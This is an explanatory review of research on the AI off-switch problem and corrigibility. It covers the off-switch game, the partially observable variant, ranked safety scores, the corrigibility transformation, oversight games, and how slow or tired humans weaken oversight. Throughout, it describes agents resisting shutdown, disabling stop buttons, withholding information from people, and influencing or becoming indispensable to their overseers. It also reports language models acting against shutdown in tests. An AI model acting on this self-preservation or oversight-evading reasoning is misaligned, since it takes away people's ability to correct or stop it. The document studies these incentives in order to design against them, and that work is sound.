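An agent certain of +2 prefers to act whenever $e$ is above zero, because the person can only make things worse. That is sometimes the right choice. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

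Designers can't simply make the agent as doubtful as possible, because an agent with too little confidence in its judgement accomplishes little. The agent also has to doubt its goal, not just how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is told to maximise people's inner satisfaction and isn't sure whether opiates or stimulants would work better. It would resist being switched off while drugging people, because their objections don't count as evidence against the goal.

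An agent may also learn what people want from sources other than the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable the switch, gather that information and decide for itself. Even without tampering, an agent that becomes 99% confident of what people want after months of observation has little reason left to wait.

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

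The original game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

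| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1, because nothing is deleted | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code from its request. The person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. With these choices, the overall average is 1.

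The assistant does better by running version 1.0 code immediately and waiting only when it has version 2.0 code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is for version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, although the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time.

If the assistant could send a short message saying which code it had, the person would approve only matching combinations, raising the average to (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent able to pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the person without losing value.

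Partial remedies can backfire, though. Garber and colleagues construct cases where giving the person more information makes the agent wait less often, and where one extra possible message turns an agent that always waits into one that almost never does. If the person doesn't draw inferences from the agent's request, giving them more information can lower the payoff, so the agent might gain by keeping them less informed. A desktop agent should therefore include the facts that the decision depends on, such as the customer and amount on an invoice, in the request itself.

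### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no agent that maximises a single reward can meet Soares's five criteria in every environment where the agent gets no reward after shutdown, can replace its own rewards with much larger ones, and has a reward that wrongly counts some disasters as good. The result depends largely on the first condition, which rules out giving the agent extra reward to make up for what it loses by being shut down, so it does not show whether utility indifference works.

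Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five scores, weighted so that a higher one always outweighs those below it. From highest to lowest, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Suppose the task score runs from −10 to 10 and the first score has a weight of 100. The agent gets +1 on the first score for waiting and −1 for acting alone, a difference of 200 after weighting. The task score can make up at most 20 of that.

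For a single decision, Nayebi proves that this agent waits whenever it can, and that the chance of failure stays small if the agent has learned each score accurately. The proof for longer tasks requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest score possible in one step, where γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Because of the ranking, the smallest margin is less than a quarter of that score. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, but agents that plan over many steps normally use a γ close to 1.

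An agent that always waits for approval sends its user many requests. The proof that the user benefits assumes they refuse every harmful request, but evidence of approval fatigue casts doubt on this assumption.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) first lets the agent refuse a shutdown without penalty, so the agent has no reason to block the request in advance. The transformation then scores each action by how well it would have turned out if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

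In Hudson's example, an agent walks to a target and passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can detour to press a button that disables such requests. The values in the table are assumed.

| What the agent does | Original value | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the target and would refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Goes straight to the target and would accept shutdown | 7 | **10.1** |
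| Presses the button first and would refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Presses the button first and would accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now does best by going straight to the target and accepting any request. In Hudson's grid-world experiments, standard training produced agents that resisted shutdown, and the transformation prevented this.

The method assumes that the agent maximizes only the reward for its current choice and can predict the outcome of refusing. Every other way of blocking a request must also carry a penalty. If unplugging the button carried none, the agent would have no reason not to do it. The method also gives the agent a working way to refuse, which would be dangerous if the training failed. A desktop agent's stop key is safer in this respect because the surrounding program enforces it and the model cannot block it.

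### Letting the agent ask for oversight

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let the agent choose at each step between acting alone and asking, while the person chooses between trusting and overseeing. The person can correct the agent only if it asks and they oversee. If the game has a suitable structure and asking burdens the agent, the person is no worse off whenever the agent gains by acting alone more often.

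Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as requirements the designer must meet by setting the costs and penalties. In their grid-world test, the agent learned to ask when it was near lava, and the simulated person learned to oversee at the same points. A second test used a language model in place of the person, so neither test shows how real people would behave.

In Overman and Bayati's game, the person cannot intervene unless the agent asks. They designed it this way to isolate the agent's reasons for deferring, but it makes the game a poor model for a car, where the driver has to be able to override the machine without being asked. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives each side private information and applies separate penalties for asking and overseeing. If the agent asks and the person simply trusts it, the request incurs a penalty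 without achieving anything.

### Is human control a cost under almost any goal?

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that human control is a disadvantage to any agent that treats its goal as settled. The agent's expected loss is the probability of an override multiplied by the average loss when one happens. If there is a 5% chance that people will override the agent, at an average loss of 80, its expected loss is 4. The agent would gain by removing that risk if it lost less than 4 in doing so.

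Clark argues that a goal of promoting human welfare doesn't fully solve the problem. It gives the agent a reason not to harm people in general, but the agent could still influence the few who control the switch, or make itself indispensable to them. If the goal adds up the welfare of a million people, harm to ten overseers hardly changes the total. Clark accepts that this argument fails if the goal forbids manipulating anyone or counts a loss of human control as a harm to everyone.

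The best reply to Clark is that an override can be useful to the agent. Suppose half of overrides lose the agent 80 units of value, and the other half prevent a mistake that would have lost it 200. With a 5% chance of an override, human control is worth 0.05 × (0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 80) = 3 units to the agent. Clark agrees that the original argument doesn't apply to such an agent, and defines a settled agent as one that expects no correction of its goal or its errors. It is an open question how many real agents are settled.

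The incentive to resist may also be too weak to matter when people rarely need to stop the agent. For example, if the chance of an override is 0.5%, the agent expects to lose only 0.4 from human control, so it wouldn't give up 1 to evade it.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether the formal arguments support fears of catastrophe. An agent that would rather keep running may still prefer to stop once someone asks, much as a dog drops something it would like to eat when told to. The request is also evidence that continuing would be harmful. Thorstad accepts that some language models have acted against shutdown in tests, but considers this weak evidence about what they would do in a catastrophe.

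The point about evidence is less convincing when the agent can interfere before anyone asks it to stop. If it hides a mistake, nobody makes the request it could have learned from. An agent that cares about people's wishes might still admit the mistake, but that assumes much of what designers are trying to achieve.

Thorstad also warns that some solutions make agents less useful. One method trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or ten in a long one. A fully neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5 coins, even if its owner would be happy for it to keep running. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how strongly ordinary agents resist shutdown, which researchers don't yet know.

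### Three requirements for a useful stop

Carey and Everitt define what people need from an agent without assuming much about how it reasons. Their example is a chatbot that earns reward for the time a person spends talking to it. It might talk the person out of leaving, or open a new window after they tell it to stop. They set three requirements:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the person tells it to.
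- **Vigilance:** the person asks for a shutdown whenever stopping is better than continuing, given what they know. The agent has to behave in a way that keeps this true.
- **Caution:** stopping the agent leaves the person no worse off than an agreed neutral level.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three benefits the person on average, or at least does no harm. An agent that lacked caution could still meet the other two by making itself indispensable, so that stopping it would always be the worse choice.

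Each requirement corresponds to a design problem in shared workspaces.

| Requirement | Car | Factory robot | Desktop agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the stop | The driver's steering and braking take priority | The arm stops before it reaches the worker | The program blocks the next click and ends any background processes |
| Keep the person informed enough to use it | The car shows its mode and requests a takeover early | The worker can see whether the arm is stopped or about to restart | The user can see what the agent has done in other windows |
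| Make stopping harmless | The car slows down and finds a safe place to stop | The arm keeps hold of its load and can release a trapped hand | The agent leaves no half-finished transfers or duplicate invoices |

A factory robot relies on the person least, because a scanner triggers the stop whether or not the worker has noticed the danger. The desktop agent relies on its user most, since no sensor can detect that an email should go to a different customer and the user may be the only one who knows.

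This definition requires an agent to obey even instructions that would rarely arise in normal use, while a weaker version covers only the instructions people actually give. Most stop tests repeat ordinary interruptions, so they measure something closer to the weaker version.

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that does the task as well as possible within the three requirements. Its drawback is that vigilance and caution depend on what the person values, and an agent that already knew this would need instructions much less. They suggest partial substitutes, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans and to prefer actions with small or reversible effects. A desktop agent's undo record serves the same purpose.

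An alternative is an agent that shuts down whenever the person would want it to, without being told. This needs less supervision, but the agent may ignore an actual instruction that conflicts with its own estimate of what the person wants. If the person has changed their mind, they have then lost control of the agent.

### What changes when people are slow, mistaken or absent

The theorems make assumptions about people that the evidence on drivers and software users contradicts.

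| Assumption | Where it appears | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| The person answers immediately and at no cost | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues; Garber and colleagues | Drivers usually take seconds to respond to a takeover request, and some take far longer |
| The person stops every harmful action | Carey and Everitt; Nayebi's proof of benefit | Testers of a coding agent refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands |
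| The person understands how the agent decides when to wait | Garber and colleagues | Pilots and drivers misread what their automation is doing |
| Someone is there to answer | All of these models except the oversight games, where the person may choose not to look | Drivers fall asleep, and desktop users go to lunch |

Delay reduces the value of waiting. If each second of waiting lowers the payoff by 0.1 in the original example and the person errs 10% of the time, waiting $t$ seconds for an answer is worth 0.96 − 0.1$t$. Waiting therefore beats acting or switching off only if the answer comes within 9.6 seconds.

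A confident agent has much less reason to wait. At 90% confidence, waiting for the same person is worth 1.59 before accounting for delay, and acting at once is worth 1.5. The delay cancels the benefit of the person's judgement after 0.9 seconds, which is less time than most drivers need to take over. If each second of delay reduces the value by only 0.001, as it might for an invoice, the agent can wait 90 seconds.

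People need time to judge correctly, so hurrying them isn't a solution. Suppose a person who answers instantly is guessing, with a 50% error rate that halves every two seconds they take. With the original odds and a loss of 0.1 for each second of delay, waiting is worth 0.40 if they answer after two seconds, 0.50 after four and 0.45 after six. Designers face this trade-off when they choose a time budget for a driver.

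A time limit matters when the person may be absent. Suppose the person is there half the time and answers after three seconds, with a 10% error rate. If the agent gives up and switches off after ten seconds, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.66 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.17. With a four-second limit, waiting is worth 0.13. But a shorter limit also cuts off people who are present but slow, so the limit has to reflect how long people take to answer.

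Tired reviewers mostly approve, so they are more likely to allow a bad action than to stop a good one. The formula 1.2 − 2.4$e$ assumes that these mistakes are equally likely. If someone allowed every good action and refused only 13.6% of bad ones, waiting for them would be worth 1.2 × 0.136 = 0.16, even if they answered instantly. Mode confusion can also let bad actions through, since a user who thinks the agent has already stopped won't press the button.

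An agent that defers only when it calculates that waiting is worthwhile will tend to bypass people who are slow, tired or confused. That calculation is useful for deciding when to ask a question, but it is a bad way to decide whether to obey someone who has pressed stop, because the agent's confidence may be misplaced. Designers can let the agent choose when to ask and still use a mechanism outside the agent to enforce the stop.

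Designers can also reduce the risk or lost time that comes with waiting for a person. A car can slow down as it requests a takeover, and a desktop agent can work on the next invoice until the user answers.
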